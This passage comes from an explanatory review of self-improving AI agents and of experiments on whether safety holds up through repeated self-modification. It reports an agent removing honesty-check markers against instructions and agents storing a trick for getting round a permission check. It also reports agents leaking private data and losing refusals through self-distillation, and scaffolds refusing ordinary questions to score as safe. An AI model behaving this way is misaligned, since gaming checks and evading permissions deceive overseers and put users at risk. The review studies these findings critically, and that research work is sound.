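The Darwin and Huxley-Gödel machines base each change on one failed attempt at one task, and such a failure often has many possible explanations. The Mendel Gödel Machine uses more of the archive. It keeps the Huxley-Gödel rule for choosing parents and adds two ways of making a child. In "reaction-norm mutation", an agent compares its own attempts at different tasks and looks for a weakness they share. In "cross-lineage hybridization", an agent that failed a task studies the record of an agent from another lineage, preferably one that solved the task, and writes the useful behaviour into its own code.

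A simple model in the paper shows why comparison could help. Suppose a scaffold has 100 features, a few of them faulty, and each task depends on five. If one fault caused a failure, randomly guessing which of the task's five features is faulty is right 20% of the time. If the same fault caused failures on two tasks, it must be among the features both tasks need, and there are about 1.16 of these on average (1 + 4²/99). A random guess among them is right at least 86% of the time.

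The advantage depends on the two failures sharing a cause that the model can recognise. When Liu and colleagues simulated a case in which comparing the failures did not improve the diagnosis, their method did about as well as the Huxley-Gödel Machine.

The main experiment used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, and allowed 200 tests and 24 self-modifications. On a subset of Polyglot, the initial agent scored 50.8%, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent 77.9%, and the Mendel Gödel Machine's 93.2%. The subset officially has 60 exercises, but these percentages fit 59, with 30 solved at the start and 55 at the end. The team then froze the best agent and ran it on all 225 Polyglot exercises, where it solved 210, or 93.3%. The headline rise from 50.8% to 93.3% therefore compares scores on two different sets, which makes little difference because the final agent did equally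 well on both. If it again solved 55 exercises from the subset, it solved about 94% of the rest, which had not been used in its evolution.

The winning agent was only three modifications away from the first:

- The first told the model to read the existing code and tests before writing anything.
- The second made it copy the exact names, inputs and error messages that the tests expect into a written plan, follow the plan and check the result against it.
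- The third made it run the task's test suite, read the errors and repair its answer, up to five times.

The last of these changes what the score means. The paper states that agents had no access to private tests or their results during evolution, but it describes the winner as running "the task's test suite". If those tests largely match the ones that determine the score, the 93.3% score measures how often the agent can pass tests it can read and run. This is useful because programmers often have such tests, but passing them is easier than writing a correct program from a description.

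Retries alone could account for much of the gain. If the original agent had a 50.8% chance of solving each exercise and made five independent attempts, with a test that caught every failure, it would solve 1 − 0.492^5, or 97%, of them. Retries would achieve less in practice because real exercises vary in difficulty and attempts are not independent. A scaffold can still produce a very large gain without making the model better at writing a program on its first try.

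Liu and colleagues also point out that their agent beat GPT-5, which they estimate to be about 117 times as large. The GPT-5 score comes from a public leaderboard and was obtained with a different scaffold, so the two models weren't compared under equal conditions.

With DeepSeek-V4-Pro in place of Qwen, the same scaffold scored 96.9% on all 225 exercises, but that score alone doesn't show how much the scaffold contributed. A separate experiment gives a better idea. A scaffold evolved with Qwen on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score on those tasks from 45% to 75%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 50% to 66.7%. The scaffold therefore did not depend on one model's peculiarities. Because it was tested on the same tasks it evolved on, though, the result is weak evidence of how it would do on new ones.

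### Improvement without task scores

ELITE (November 2026), the method in which an agent writes several modifications and merges the compatible ones, never tests its candidates on benchmark tasks during evolution. In the main experiment, Ren and colleagues had it write seven modifications per generation for ten generations. They ran the Darwin and Huxley-Gödel machines from the same starting agent, three times each, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model. SWE-bench Pro, the set on which those two systems evolved, has longer and harder tasks than SWE-bench Verified. The average scores were:

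| Agent | SWE-bench Pro (60 tasks) | SWE-bench Verified (50) | Polyglot (50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

ELITE came within three points of the others on SWE-bench Pro and took far less time and money. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran 810 task tests in 43 hours and cost about $45. The Huxley-Gödel Machine ran 800 tests in 16 hours and cost about $30, while ELITE took 5 hours and cost about $8. These figures depend partly on how many jobs each system ran in parallel, and the researchers did not give the systems equal budgets.

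Many of the changes repaired faults visible in the code, which helps explain how an agent could improve so much without finding out whether its changes worked. One modification in the DeepSeek run made the agent's command tool report when a command had failed. Another let the tool read long output without stalling. Ren and colleagues tried the tool on a command that fails silently and on one that prints 100,000 lines. Each modification fixed one of these cases, and the merged version handled both. A competent programmer could predict without running a benchmark that these changes would help.

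ELITE also needed its checks on whether each candidate runs. Without them, its scores on the three benchmarks fell to 59.4%, 51.3% and 45.3%, all below the initial agent's. In one run, however, the checks rejected seven of 48 modifications, six of them wrongly.

With Qwen-3.7-Plus as the model, the gains on SWE-bench Pro were smaller. The score rose from 33.3% to 45.6% with ELITE, 48.3% with the Huxley-Gödel Machine and 50.0% with the Darwin Gödel Machine. ELITE again did best on the other two benchmarks. The results for the two Gödel machines with this model come from only one run each.

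### Sampling error and luck

A score p on 60 tasks estimates how the agent would do on all tasks of that kind, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/60). For p = 0.856 this is about 4.5 percentage points, so a 95% range extends roughly nine points either way.

Averaging three runs doesn't reduce the sampling error to 4.5/√3, because all the runs used the same 60 tasks. If those tasks happen to suit the agent, every run scores higher. This explains why ELITE's three scores on SWE-bench Pro differed by only 1.7 points even though the sampling error is much larger. Comparing systems on the same tasks cancels some of the error, since an easy set raises all their scores. Even so, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's lead over ELITE is less than two tasks, which is too small to show that it is better.

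The largest gains are too big to be sampling error. On Polyglot, the Mendel Gödel Machine's 42-point gain is nearly six times the combined standard error of the two scores. But its advantage over the Huxley-Gödel Machine comes from one run of each, and could be due to luck because the searches make random choices. At the end of its run, the Huxley-Gödel Machine selected an agent it had tested only 14 times, so it could easily have missed a better one in its archive.

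The Mendel Gödel Machine's ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time, suggest the same. Without hybridization it scored 74.6%, below the 77.9% of the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which has neither of the new methods. Either reaction-norm mutation hurts performance without hybridization, or these results vary by several points by chance. The second seems more likely because removing reaction-norm mutation also lowered the score, to 79.7%. On SWE-bench Verified, the Mendel Gödel Machine beat the Huxley-Gödel Machine by only three tasks out of 60.

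### Fitting the benchmark

The Darwin and Huxley-Gödel machines used results from the 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks to decide which agents to develop, and Ren and colleagues then scored the final agents on the same tasks. The agents' scores of 86.7% and 88.3% therefore don't measure how well they handle unfamiliar tasks. Nearly all of the improvement failed to carry over to the other two benchmarks, where their average scores were within 1.3 points of the initial agent's.

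ELITE had not used those tasks during its evolution, so its 85.6% is a fairer measure. It also gained 9.3 points on SWE-bench Verified and 5.3 on Polyglot. Each of its three runs beat every run of the other two systems on both benchmarks, so luck in the search is an unlikely explanation. However, all 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified came from two Python projects, Django and Sphinx, and the standard error on 50 tasks is between six and seven points.

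A variant of ELITE shows the trade-off within one system. In each round, it tested all seven modifications on 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks and kept the best one instead of merging modifications. It scored 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro, the highest in the study, but did worse than ordinary ELITE on both other benchmarks. The researchers ran this variant only once.

Using task results does not always have this effect. Liu and colleagues took agents that had evolved on Polyglot and ran them on 60 tasks from each of two other benchmarks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's agent went from 16.7% to 13.3% on SWE-bench Pro and from 41.7% to 43.3% on SWE-bench Multilingual. The Mendel Gödel Machine's agent reached 26.7% and 55.0%. Neither gain is much more than one and a half standard errors on its own, but both are in the same direction. An agent may make more general repairs when it compares several failures than when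 it works from a single one.

Faults in a benchmark can also mislead the search. In one SICA task, agents had to find where a program defines a symbol, and scores never rose above 43%. Robeyns and colleagues partly blame bad data, because some of the symbols belonged to libraries they had not installed. A selection rule counts such failures the same way as weaknesses in the agent, so effort may go into problems that no agent can solve.

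Other faults can reward the wrong skill. Suppose six of 60 tasks have tests that require an exact error message that the task description doesn't mention. An agent that works only from the descriptions can score at most 90%, while one that copies the messages from the tests can score higher without being a better programmer. The Mendel Gödel Machine's winning scaffold includes this kind of copying, which is sensible when the tests are part of the specification but less useful when they are missing or wrong.

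Public benchmarks may also be in the model's training data, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. This would raise the scores of old and new scaffolds alike, so it can't by itself explain the difference between them. But a new scaffold could still help the model reproduce an answer from its training data, for example by having it read the tests first.

### How far a scaffold can take a fixed model

A scaffold can give a model better tools, more attempts and more useful information, but it cannot add knowledge that neither the model nor its tools can supply. Improving a crude scaffold should therefore produce large gains at first and smaller ones later, and the experiments mostly fit this pattern.

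ELITE started from a crude agent whose editor showed only the first 10,000 characters of a file and could change a file only by replacing it completely. In the run that Ren and colleagues examined closely, six of the seven modifications in the first successful generation each raised the SWE-bench Pro score on its own, from 60% to between 76.7% and 83.3%. The seventh lowered it to 3.3%. The merged agent scored 81.7%, and the four later updates together added only 5 points, with two temporary declines. The starting agent must have been easy to improve, since so many different changes each brought a large gain.

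ELITE gained less when it started from mini-swe-agent, an established scaffold. With Claude Opus 5.5, a leading model of autumn 2026, six updates raised the score on SWE-bench Pro from 71.7% to 83.3%, and scores rose by 8 points on SWE-bench Verified and 6 on Polyglot. This was a single run, but it shows that the method can still help a strong model with a reasonable scaffold. The 12-point gain on SWE-bench Pro may be a better guide than the 42-point gain to what companies could expect from their own agents.

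SICA improved even less on tasks that depend mainly on reasoning. Its starting agent averaged 76% on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and later versions did little better. The agent could call the reasoning model o3-mini, which by itself scores 87% on AIME and 79% on GPQA at its highest effort, so the agent did worse than one of its own components. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that the scaffold's extra reasoning steps interrupted reasoning that the model already did well.

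A smaller model can also do better than a larger one. Liu and colleagues repeated their SWE-bench Verified experiment with Qwen3-Coder-Next, which has 80 billion parameters and specialises in programming. Its score rose from 33.3% to 41.7%, while the smaller Qwen3.6 rose from 68.3% to 78.3%. The larger model is weaker at general reasoning, and the researchers think it was worse at working out why an agent had failed. The gains differ by only one task, though, so the experiment shows a difference in ability much more clearly than a difference in self-improvement.

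### Whether later versions make better improvements

Bootstrapping would be much more powerful if each version were also better than its parent at producing a successor. Rising task scores don't establish this, because an editor that never improved would also raise them by fixing one fault after another.

The most direct evidence comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues compared with a version in which the initial agent made every modification, as in the "Teacher" arrangement. The full system, in which each parent edits its own code, scored higher, so some of the agents' gains in programming seem to have helped them with self-modification. Hyperagents reports that its system developed better ways of making changes, such as keeping a memory of earlier attempts, and that these also helped in other kinds of task. Both results come from searches that were repeated only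 a few times, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

The progress curves show no acceleration. SICA's best score on SWE-bench Verified rose in rounds 3, 4, 9 and 14, with longer gaps between the later gains. In the ELITE run with five successful updates, three came in the first five generations and two in the last five. The agents may still have become better editors, because the remaining faults were probably harder to fix.

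The Huxley-Gödel rule doesn't separate these explanations either. A parent's descendants may do well because the parent is good at making changes, or because they inherit its good scaffold. A cleaner experiment would have an early agent and a late one each improve a copy of the same third agent, with the same budget, and compare the improved copies on new tasks.

The chains in these experiments are also short. The Mendel Gödel Machine's winner is three modifications away from the first agent, and ELITE's final agents in the two runs described here are five and six modifications away. In the earlier toy model, a loss of 1% per generation leaves about 94% of a safety property after six steps. A loss of that size would have been hard to distinguish from sampling error on 60 tasks, even if someone had measured refusal or honesty along these chains.

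## Experiments on what safety behaviour survives repeated self-improvement

Most tests of self-rewriting coding agents count solved tasks, but other researchers have measured refusal, honesty or privacy before and after an agent improves itself. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this work, distinguishes a single unsafe act from a fault that passes to later versions. It describes two coding agents that get round a permission check. One keeps nothing from the episode, while the other stores the trick as a skill, gets a high score for the finished task and uses the skill again. A model trained on the second agent's records may then learn the trick too.

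In most of the experiments so far, some safety property got worse after self-improvement. Very few of them followed the property over many versions.

### An agent that removed the check on its honesty

Language-model agents sometimes claim to have run a program's tests when they haven't, and may write a fake log to match. The agent later reads the log as if it were real and concludes that its code works. Zhang and colleagues, who built the Darwin Gödel Machine, ran a separate experiment in which they asked the system to reduce such false claims. They checked for these claims using special markers that accompany tool use in the agent's logs.

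Some of the resulting changes were real improvements. But one agent got a top score by removing the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The check then found no false claims because it had nothing to examine.

In this case the agent's honesty score rose without the agent becoming more honest. A search that picks parents by score would favour this agent, so its descendants would probably inherit the disabled check. Zhang and colleagues could find the trick because they kept a record of every change to the code. A single case shows that this can happen, but not how often. It also suggests keeping the code that measures safety where the agent can't edit it.

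### Harmful side effects of ordinary updates

In 2025 Shao, Ren and colleagues introduced the term "misevolution" for harmful changes that arise from an agent's own improvement, without an attacker. Their study, *Your Agent May Misevolve*, covered four pathways:

- **Weights.** Models that trained on tasks or data they had generated themselves lost some of their earlier safety training.
- **Memory.** Agents became less likely to refuse harmful requests as they accumulated records of past work. An agent could also learn a bad shortcut from its records. For example, a customer service agent might notice that refunds earn high ratings and start offering them to people who only had a question.
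- **Tools.** Agents wrote tools with security flaws and reused them in later tasks where the flaws mattered. They also often failed to notice malicious code in tools they took from public sources.
- **Workflow.** A search for a better sequence of steps could raise performance on programming tasks and produce an agent that refused fewer harmful requests.

The problem affected even agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models at the time.

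Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *SEABench*, object that such comparisons show an average decline but not that self-improvement caused any particular failure. Agents' behaviour varies somewhat from run to run, so an agent may fail a test after an update that did not cause the failure. They also point out that the study relied on existing benchmarks, which were not designed to detect changes that cause trouble only much later and in a different context.

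### Tracing a failure to an update

SEABench tests an agent as a personal assistant with access to 89 files about a fictional user, including emails, bank records and medical appointments. The benchmark has 48 sequences of ten tasks. In the first five tasks, the agent does ordinary work, receives feedback and may update one part of its scaffold: its standing instructions, its memory procedures, or its tools and skills. The researchers then switch off updates and use the last five tasks to test safety. No task asks for anything harmful, and the agent can complete every test safely.

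For instance, feedback on an early task leads one agent to adopt a standing rule that helps with that task. Later, the agent follows the same rule when writing to someone else and discloses access information that the recipient doesn't need.

To check whether self-improvement caused a failure, Das and colleagues give the same test to a twin agent that has never updated itself. If only the updated agent fails, a language model rates from 1 to 5 how well that agent's earlier updates explain the failure. A failure rated at least 4 counts as caused by self-improvement.

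Across three models, the updated agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests (43.9%) and their twins failed none. The updated agents also completed more tasks, 47.2% compared with 35.7%. The twins failed no tests mostly because of how the researchers chose them. They kept tests that the twin passed, and had a program rewrite each one up to five times in search of a version that only the updated agent would fail. The 43.9% therefore doesn't estimate how often such failures occur in everyday use, and Das and colleagues say that their cases may not be representative.

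Comparing twins doesn't by itself rule out chance. Suppose that updates make no difference and that each agent fails a test 30% of the time. The updated agent will then fail while its twin passes in 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of paired runs. The model that examines the updates may still find an update that seems to explain the failure.

A better comparison uses all the versions of the tests that the program tried, including those it rejected. There were 3,435 of these:

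| Result | Number of test versions |
|---|---|
| Both agents failed | 591 |
| Only the updated agent failed | 514 |
| Only the twin failed | 242 |
| Both passed | 2,088 |

If the updates had no effect, the two middle numbers should each be about 378. They actually differ by 272, or about 8% of all versions, which is much too large to be luck. The 8% may still be too high for ordinary use, because the program was looking for failures by the updated agent, and the versions of one test resemble each other. But the difference is good evidence that self-improvement made these agents less safe, though by less than a drop from 44% to zero.

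Agents that updated their tools and skills failed 55.8% of the selected tests, compared with 38.8% for those that updated their standing instructions and 37.1% for those that updated their memory. One agent wrote a tool that removed private details only if the caller asked, when it should have removed them by default. In the standing instructions, failures often came from a rule that began with "always" and overrode an earlier safety rule. Failure rates also varied widely by model. Agents that updated their memory procedures failed 70.0% of the tests on Kimi K2.5 and 18.8% on Grok 4.3.

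In the same study, Kimi K2.5's written reasoning kept an unsupported claim in 69.6% of runs by updated agents and 43.3% of runs by their twins. The decline was visible in the text, and Das and colleagues built a monitor to look for it. The monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harmful responses that came from changed instructions or memory, but only 55% of those that came from changed tools, where the fault can be in the tool's code without appearing in the agent's reasoning.

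The method attributes failures to self-improvement as a whole. To attribute a failure to one update, researchers would need to compare the agent with a copy that differed only in that update. Das and colleagues left that comparison for later work.

### Rewarding safety during the search

The agents in the misevolution and SEABench studies improved at their tasks without any reward for staying safe. *AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) added safety to the selection rule. Its system starts with seven human-designed scaffolds, and in each generation Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes ten more by changing or combining earlier ones. Each scaffold organises calls to a smaller model, GPT-4o mini. The system scores each scaffold on ability and on the share of adversarial requests it handles safely. It then groups scaffolds of similar design, and a scaffold can become a parent unless another in its group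 beats it on one score and at least matches it on the other.

Rosser and Foerster ran the search three times for 20 generations, with a different test of ability each time: DROP for reading comprehension, MMLU for general knowledge and GPQA for science. They then picked the scaffold with the best combined score. The next table compares it with the best of the seven original scaffolds on each measure:

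| Run | Ability, best original | Ability, chosen scaffold | Safety, best original | Safety, chosen scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 78.0 | 62.0 | 40.8% | 86.0% |
| MMLU | 81.6 | 84.0 | 40.8% | 84.4% |
| GPQA | 32.4 | 36.8 | 40.8% | 49.2% |

Safety scores rose by about 111%, 107% and 21% of their original values, which averages to the 79.4% that Rosser and Foerster report. They also report that ability stayed the same or improved. This is true of the MMLU and GPQA runs, but in the DROP run, which had the largest safety gain, the chosen scaffold's ability score was 16 points below that of the best original scaffold and about the same as that of the worst. Another scaffold from the DROP run scored 79.0 for ability but only 46.4% for safety.

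Some scaffolds also scored well on safety by being unhelpful. One handled 95.2% of the adversarial requests safely, largely by refusing to answer questions outside its speciality. It scored 49.6% on TruthfulQA, which Rosser and Foerster used to check that scaffolds still gave helpful answers, while all the original scaffolds scored at least 85%. A selection rule based only on safety would have chosen this scaffold, but the researchers excluded scaffolds like it when they picked the best ones.

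Rosser and Foerster also ran the search without a reward for safety, and safety scores rose slightly. This differs from the misevolution and SEABench results, so neglecting safety during self-improvement doesn't always damage it. In another run, they rewarded unsafe answers and found a scaffold that answered unsafely 81.6% of the time, compared with 76.8% for the worst original scaffold. They took this as a sign that scaffolds weaken a model's safety more easily than they strengthen it. That seems doubtful, because the difference is no larger than the margin of error, and the searches that rewarded safety changed safety scores much more.

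AgentBreeder is good evidence that a search can improve refusals if people measure and reward them. It is weaker evidence about bootstrapping, because an unchanged Claude 3.5 Sonnet designed every generation, so the scaffolds did not have to remain good at designing safe successors.

### Limiting how far answers drift

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, tried to keep an AI system safe by stopping it when it had changed too much. They had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, revise its answers to 189 tasks up to 20 times each. After every revision a program compared the answer with the original and computed a "Goal Drift Index":

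GDI = 0.38 × change in meaning + 0.29 × change in the distribution of answers + 0.21 × change in format + 0.12 × change in vocabulary

The weights came from a small set of examples in which people had marked substantial drift. The process stopped if the index exceeded 0.44, if an answer broke all its constraints, or if quality had stopped improving.

The average quality score rose from 0.672 to 0.795 on programming and from 0.689 to 0.805 on mathematics, with no broken constraints. On questions that test truthfulness, the score rose only from 0.678 to 0.704, and the model broke constraints 170 times. In 91 of these cases it made something up, and in 48 it was overconfident. This fits a general pattern that properties are easier to preserve when a program can check them exactly.

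The study supports few other conclusions. The index measures how much an answer changes, so correcting a bad mistake counts as drift, while deleting "not" from a safety instruction might hardly register. Sahoo and colleagues argue that the model would have drifted further without the safeguards, but they report no run without them. They also state twice that 173 of 189 tasks settled on a stable answer, which is 91.5%, but in one of those places they give the share as 27.5%. The model revised its answers while its weights and scaffold stayed the same, so the process never produced a successor.

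### How a model can teach itself

Self-improvement can also change the weights instead of the scaffold. Some researchers improve models through self-distillation, in which the same model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher gets extra information, such as an instruction or feedback on an earlier answer, and the student learns to answer as the teacher does without seeing that information. This can build a useful instruction into the weights, so nobody has to repeat it in every prompt.

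A language model writes an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Before each token it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Self-distillation adjusts the weights to reduce the following quantity:

loss = the sum, over all tokens in the answer, of the difference between the teacher's probabilities and the student's

The difference here is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become less alike. In the "off-policy" form of the method, the model writes the practice answer after seeing the extra information. In the "on-policy" form, the model writes the answer without that information, and only the teacher sees it when computing the probabilities.

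In recursive self-distillation, the updated student becomes the next teacher. This resembles Christiano's amplification and distillation, except that extra information replaces the team of assistants and nobody audits the student between rounds.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud, Le and colleagues showed in 2025 that removing harmful material from the teacher's answers may not be enough to make such training safe. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. They then filtered out anything that referred to the trait and trained a student on the remaining numbers. The student also came to prefer owls. The researchers called this "subliminal learning" and found that it could also transmit misaligned behaviour and that it worked through computer code as well as numbers.

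The effect did not appear when the teacher and student came from different base models. The likely reason is that training on a teacher's output moves the student's weights slightly towards the teacher's, and this changes behaviour unrelated to the data only when both models started from the same weights.

Subliminal learning matters for a chain of successors because developers often train new versions from the same base model, so a fault in one version could pass to the next through data that looks harmless to any reader. A teacher from another model family should reduce this risk, although the student could still learn faults that are visible in the data. Subliminal learning can explain how a fault spreads but not how it first arises, because the teacher must already have it.

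### Safe answers that produced an unsafe model

Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, found that misalignment can arise even when neither the teacher nor its data is unsafe at first. They used two open models, Phi-4 and Qwen3, each with about 14 billion parameters. They had another model write 20 harmful requests and confirmed that Phi-4 and Qwen3 both refused or answered safely every time.

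They then ran recursive self-distillation on those 20 requests. The teacher's extra information was a short remark, either "Excellent" or "I like Owls". Neither remark encourages harm, and adding them to the original models' prompts did not increase compliance with harmful requests. In each step, the model wrote one answer and updated its weights once, then became the teacher for the next step.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured the effect with SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests that did not include the 20 used in training. With "Excellent" and off-policy training, compliance rose from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 and from 31% to 97% for Qwen3. This took only four passes through the 20 requests for Phi-4 (80 small updates) and six for Qwen3 (120). With "I like Owls", Phi-4's compliance reached 89%. On-policy training raised compliance less, to between 47% and 57% with "Excellent", though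 "I like Owls" brought Qwen3 to 73%.

In a control experiment with the cue "Do not help with my request", compliance fell or stayed about the same. So whether the method destroys safety training depends on the cue, and the right cue may even strengthen that training.

A more realistic experiment replaced the fixed cue with comments from a simulated user, played by a smaller Qwen3 model. The researchers told it to be positive and to accept refusals, and its first comments praised Qwen3 for refusing. Compliance still rose from 31% to as much as 64%. In the on-policy version, this may be partly because the simulated user had to be positive about every answer, so it also praised harmful answers once the model began to give them.

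The models did as well as before on grade-school mathematics and on following formatting instructions, so a developer who tested only such skills would not have noticed anything wrong.

### Which prompts cause the damage

Training could make the models less safe even without harmful requests. In preliminary trials, random benign prompts did not have this effect, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues found benign prompts that did. To find them, they took a model that had already become unsafe and recorded its answers to some harmful requests, along with the original model's safe answers. They then estimated how much one training step on each candidate prompt would increase the likelihood of the unsafe answers relative to the safe ones. They trained on the prompts with the highest estimates and repeated the selection at regular intervals.

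All the results in this table use the cue "Excellent":

| Training prompts | Form | Qwen3 14B | Phi-4 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 31% | 26% |
| 20 harmful | Off-policy | 97% | 94% |
| 5 harmful, 15 random benign | Off-policy | 72% | 90% |
| 5 harmful, 15 random benign | On-policy | 14% | 75% |
| Selected benign only | Off-policy | 83% | 70% |
| Selected benign only | On-policy | 53% | 70% |

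Mixing in random benign prompts therefore gave no reliable protection, though in one case the model became safer than it was originally. The selected prompts show that people can't judge whether training data is safe just by reading it. However, a developer would be unlikely to choose those prompts by accident, since the selection method was designed to find damaging prompts and needed an unsafe model to do so. The result seems more worrying if someone wanted to sabotage a model, or if another selection process happened to favour the same prompts. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest using their estimates to screen out dangerous prompts before training.

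The effect also grew with model size. When the off-policy "Excellent" experiment was repeated on six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the smallest became slightly safer, while the largest model's compliance rose by 64 percentage points. This difference is partly because the larger models complied less at the start and so had more room to get worse. Larger models also respond more strongly to a cue in the prompt, which gives the student more to learn. These data don't show whether the trend continues in the much larger models that AI companies use.

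### Why repetition matters

Two further experiments show that safety declined only when the student became the teacher. Abdel Sadek and colleagues first trained the models directly on the original teacher's safe answers, and compliance fell slightly. They then ran off-policy self-distillation with a frozen teacher, so that the student kept learning from the original model, and compliance did not rise.

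This is probably the clearest evidence for *RSI-Env*'s distinction between "Teacher" and "Self" arrangements. Refusal survived with a fixed teacher but not with a changing one, even though the setups were otherwise nearly the same.

The researchers suspect that the cue slightly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens and that repetition amplifies the change. A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose the odds are 1 to 99 that an answer opens by complying, and that the cue multiplies these odds by 1.5. If the student fully learns from a frozen teacher, its chance of complying rises from 1% to about 1.5% and stays there. If the student becomes the teacher after each round, the odds grow by a factor of 1.5 per round, and the chance reaches 7% after five rounds and 57% after 12.

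Measurements partly support this account. The trained models differed from the original mostly in the first few tokens of their answers, and earlier research had found that safety training mainly affects those tokens. An answer that opens with "Sure" tends to continue by helping. But the toy model can't fully explain the results, because the cues did not raise overall compliance in the original models. A cue's effect must itself change during training, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues don't yet know which cues will cause problems.

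### How much these results show

Models trained for long enough broke down and repeated the cue or produced nonsense, so the researchers excluded versions that gave too many broken answers. The 97% figure comes from the remaining version that was most harmful on a separate set of test questions. It therefore shows how bad a model can get during this training, not how bad it will be at a randomly chosen point. The comparison with the control cue is still fair because the researchers chose its version the same way.

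SORRY-Bench measures whether a model complies with a request, not whether its answer gives dangerous help. For example, when asked for a guide to killing a polar bear, the altered Qwen3 complied but recommended a broadsword and a longbow. Scores on StrongREJECT, a benchmark that rates how harmful an answer is, also showed large increases in many cases, but these were often smaller than the increases on SORRY-Bench. With selected benign prompts and on-policy training, Qwen3's compliance on SORRY-Bench rose by 22 points, while its StrongREJECT score did not rise significantly.

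The updates also differ from ordinary model generations. Before releasing a new model, a company trains it on far more varied data, normally including new safety training, and tests it along the way. The experiment applied about a hundred tiny updates in a row with no repair, which corresponds to r = 0 in the earlier toy model of compounding losses. It doesn't measure how much repair would have been enough, which is what a developer would most like to know.

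### Whether every closed loop must lose its safety

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, make a much stronger claim, that a society of agents can't keep improving in complete isolation from people and also stay safe. Their argument starts from the fact that agents in a closed loop learn only from a limited sample of their own output. If a fraction p of all output shows some safe behaviour, the chance that a sample of N pieces contains none of it is

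(1 − p)^N

If a behaviour appears on average once in 10,000 pieces, a sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of missing it. Nothing in that round of training then maintains the behaviour. If it becomes rarer as a result, the next sample is even more likely to miss it. Refusals of unusual but very dangerous requests could disappear this way, because such requests rarely come up.

Wang and colleagues also use a theorem from information theory to argue that a system that receives nothing from outside can't gain information about human standards of safety. This is correct, but it only rules out an increase. To show that safety declines, they have to assume that a behaviour fades when it and similar behaviours are missing from the data. Their conclusion is therefore about what typically happens once training has concentrated on a narrow range of output, and is not an impossibility proof. Agents that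 keep a fixed set of safety examples, or an old version to compare with, could also preserve information that people supplied at the start.

Their theory doesn't explain progressive misalignment very well either. The training data for Phi-4 and Qwen3 began as safe answers to harmful requests, so the safe behaviour wasn't missing. If the theory were right, training on random benign prompts, which contain no refusals, should cause some decline. Abdel Sadek and colleagues saw none in their preliminary trials, though they could have missed a slow decline. A model may lose a safety property in at least two ways, through neglect or through small changes that training amplifies.

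The paper also describes cases from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where agents adopted an invented religion and some helped develop a plan to destroy civilisation. These cases show agents going along with each other in conversation, but they are weak evidence about inheritance because the agents may have been playing a role, and their behaviour could return to normal in a new conversation.

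### Which safety properties the experiments cover

There is far more evidence about refusal than about any other safety behaviour. Changes to an agent's memory, workflow or weights can erode it, and AgentBreeder increased refusal when the selection rule rewarded it. Researchers probably concentrate on refusal because it is easy to measure by sending a list of harmful requests and counting how many the agent answers.

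Honesty has a more mixed record. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced an agent that disabled a test for false claims, and updated agents in SEABench failed 45% of the selected tests of whether they made things up. They failed tests of privacy and of asking for permission about as often, so the damage was not specific to honesty. SAHOO's small gain in truthfulness came with many violations. In AgentBreeder's MMLU run, the safer scaffold scored 76.0% on TruthfulQA, below all the originals. These results don't yet show that people can maintain honesty by rewarding it.

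Experiments have only indirectly tested whether agents' reasoning stays readable through repeated self-improvement. SEABench's monitor could often detect harmful plans, so the reasoning text still carried useful information after the updates. But the study did not test whether the reasoning became less faithful from one version to the next, or what would happen if developers selected agents that the monitor approved.

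None of these experiments measured an agent's goals separately from its behaviour, and none tested whether agents accept correction. The agent that removed the markers disobeyed an instruction, but it did nothing to stop Zhang and colleagues from discarding it. To test this directly, researchers would tell each new version that its developers intend to restore its parent, give it a way to interfere, and record whether it does. They would have to repeat this along a chain of agents that make their own successors. According to Gong and colleagues, it is still unknown whether even better-studied protections survive long sequences of different kinds of update.

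## Can each new version be checked before it is accepted?

Most experiments on drift measured the damage after an update. An acceptance gate should catch it earlier, by examining each proposed change before accepting or rejecting it. The gate can still let an unsafe change through or reject a good one.

The second error also matters for safety, because a gate that rejects nearly every change will reject most repairs to safety properties. People are also less likely to notice this error, because they never see how the rejected version would have behaved.

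A stricter gate accepts fewer unsafe changes but rejects more safe ones. Even a strict gate can fail over a long chain of versions. If it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of accepting each unsafe change, there is a 63% chance that it accepts at least one out of a thousand.

### A budget for risk

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asked whether a gate can limit the total risk and still accept improvements forever. Let δ(n) be the probability that the gate accepts the nth proposal if it is unsafe, and TPR(n), the "true positive rate", the probability that it accepts the proposal if it is safe. Scrivens sets two conditions:

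- δ(1) + δ(2) + δ(3) + … is finite.
- TPR(1) + TPR(2) + TPR(3) + … is infinite.

Under the first condition, the gate has some chance of never accepting an unsafe change. A gate that rejects everything would meet this condition but not the second, which ensures that the gate keeps accepting good ones.

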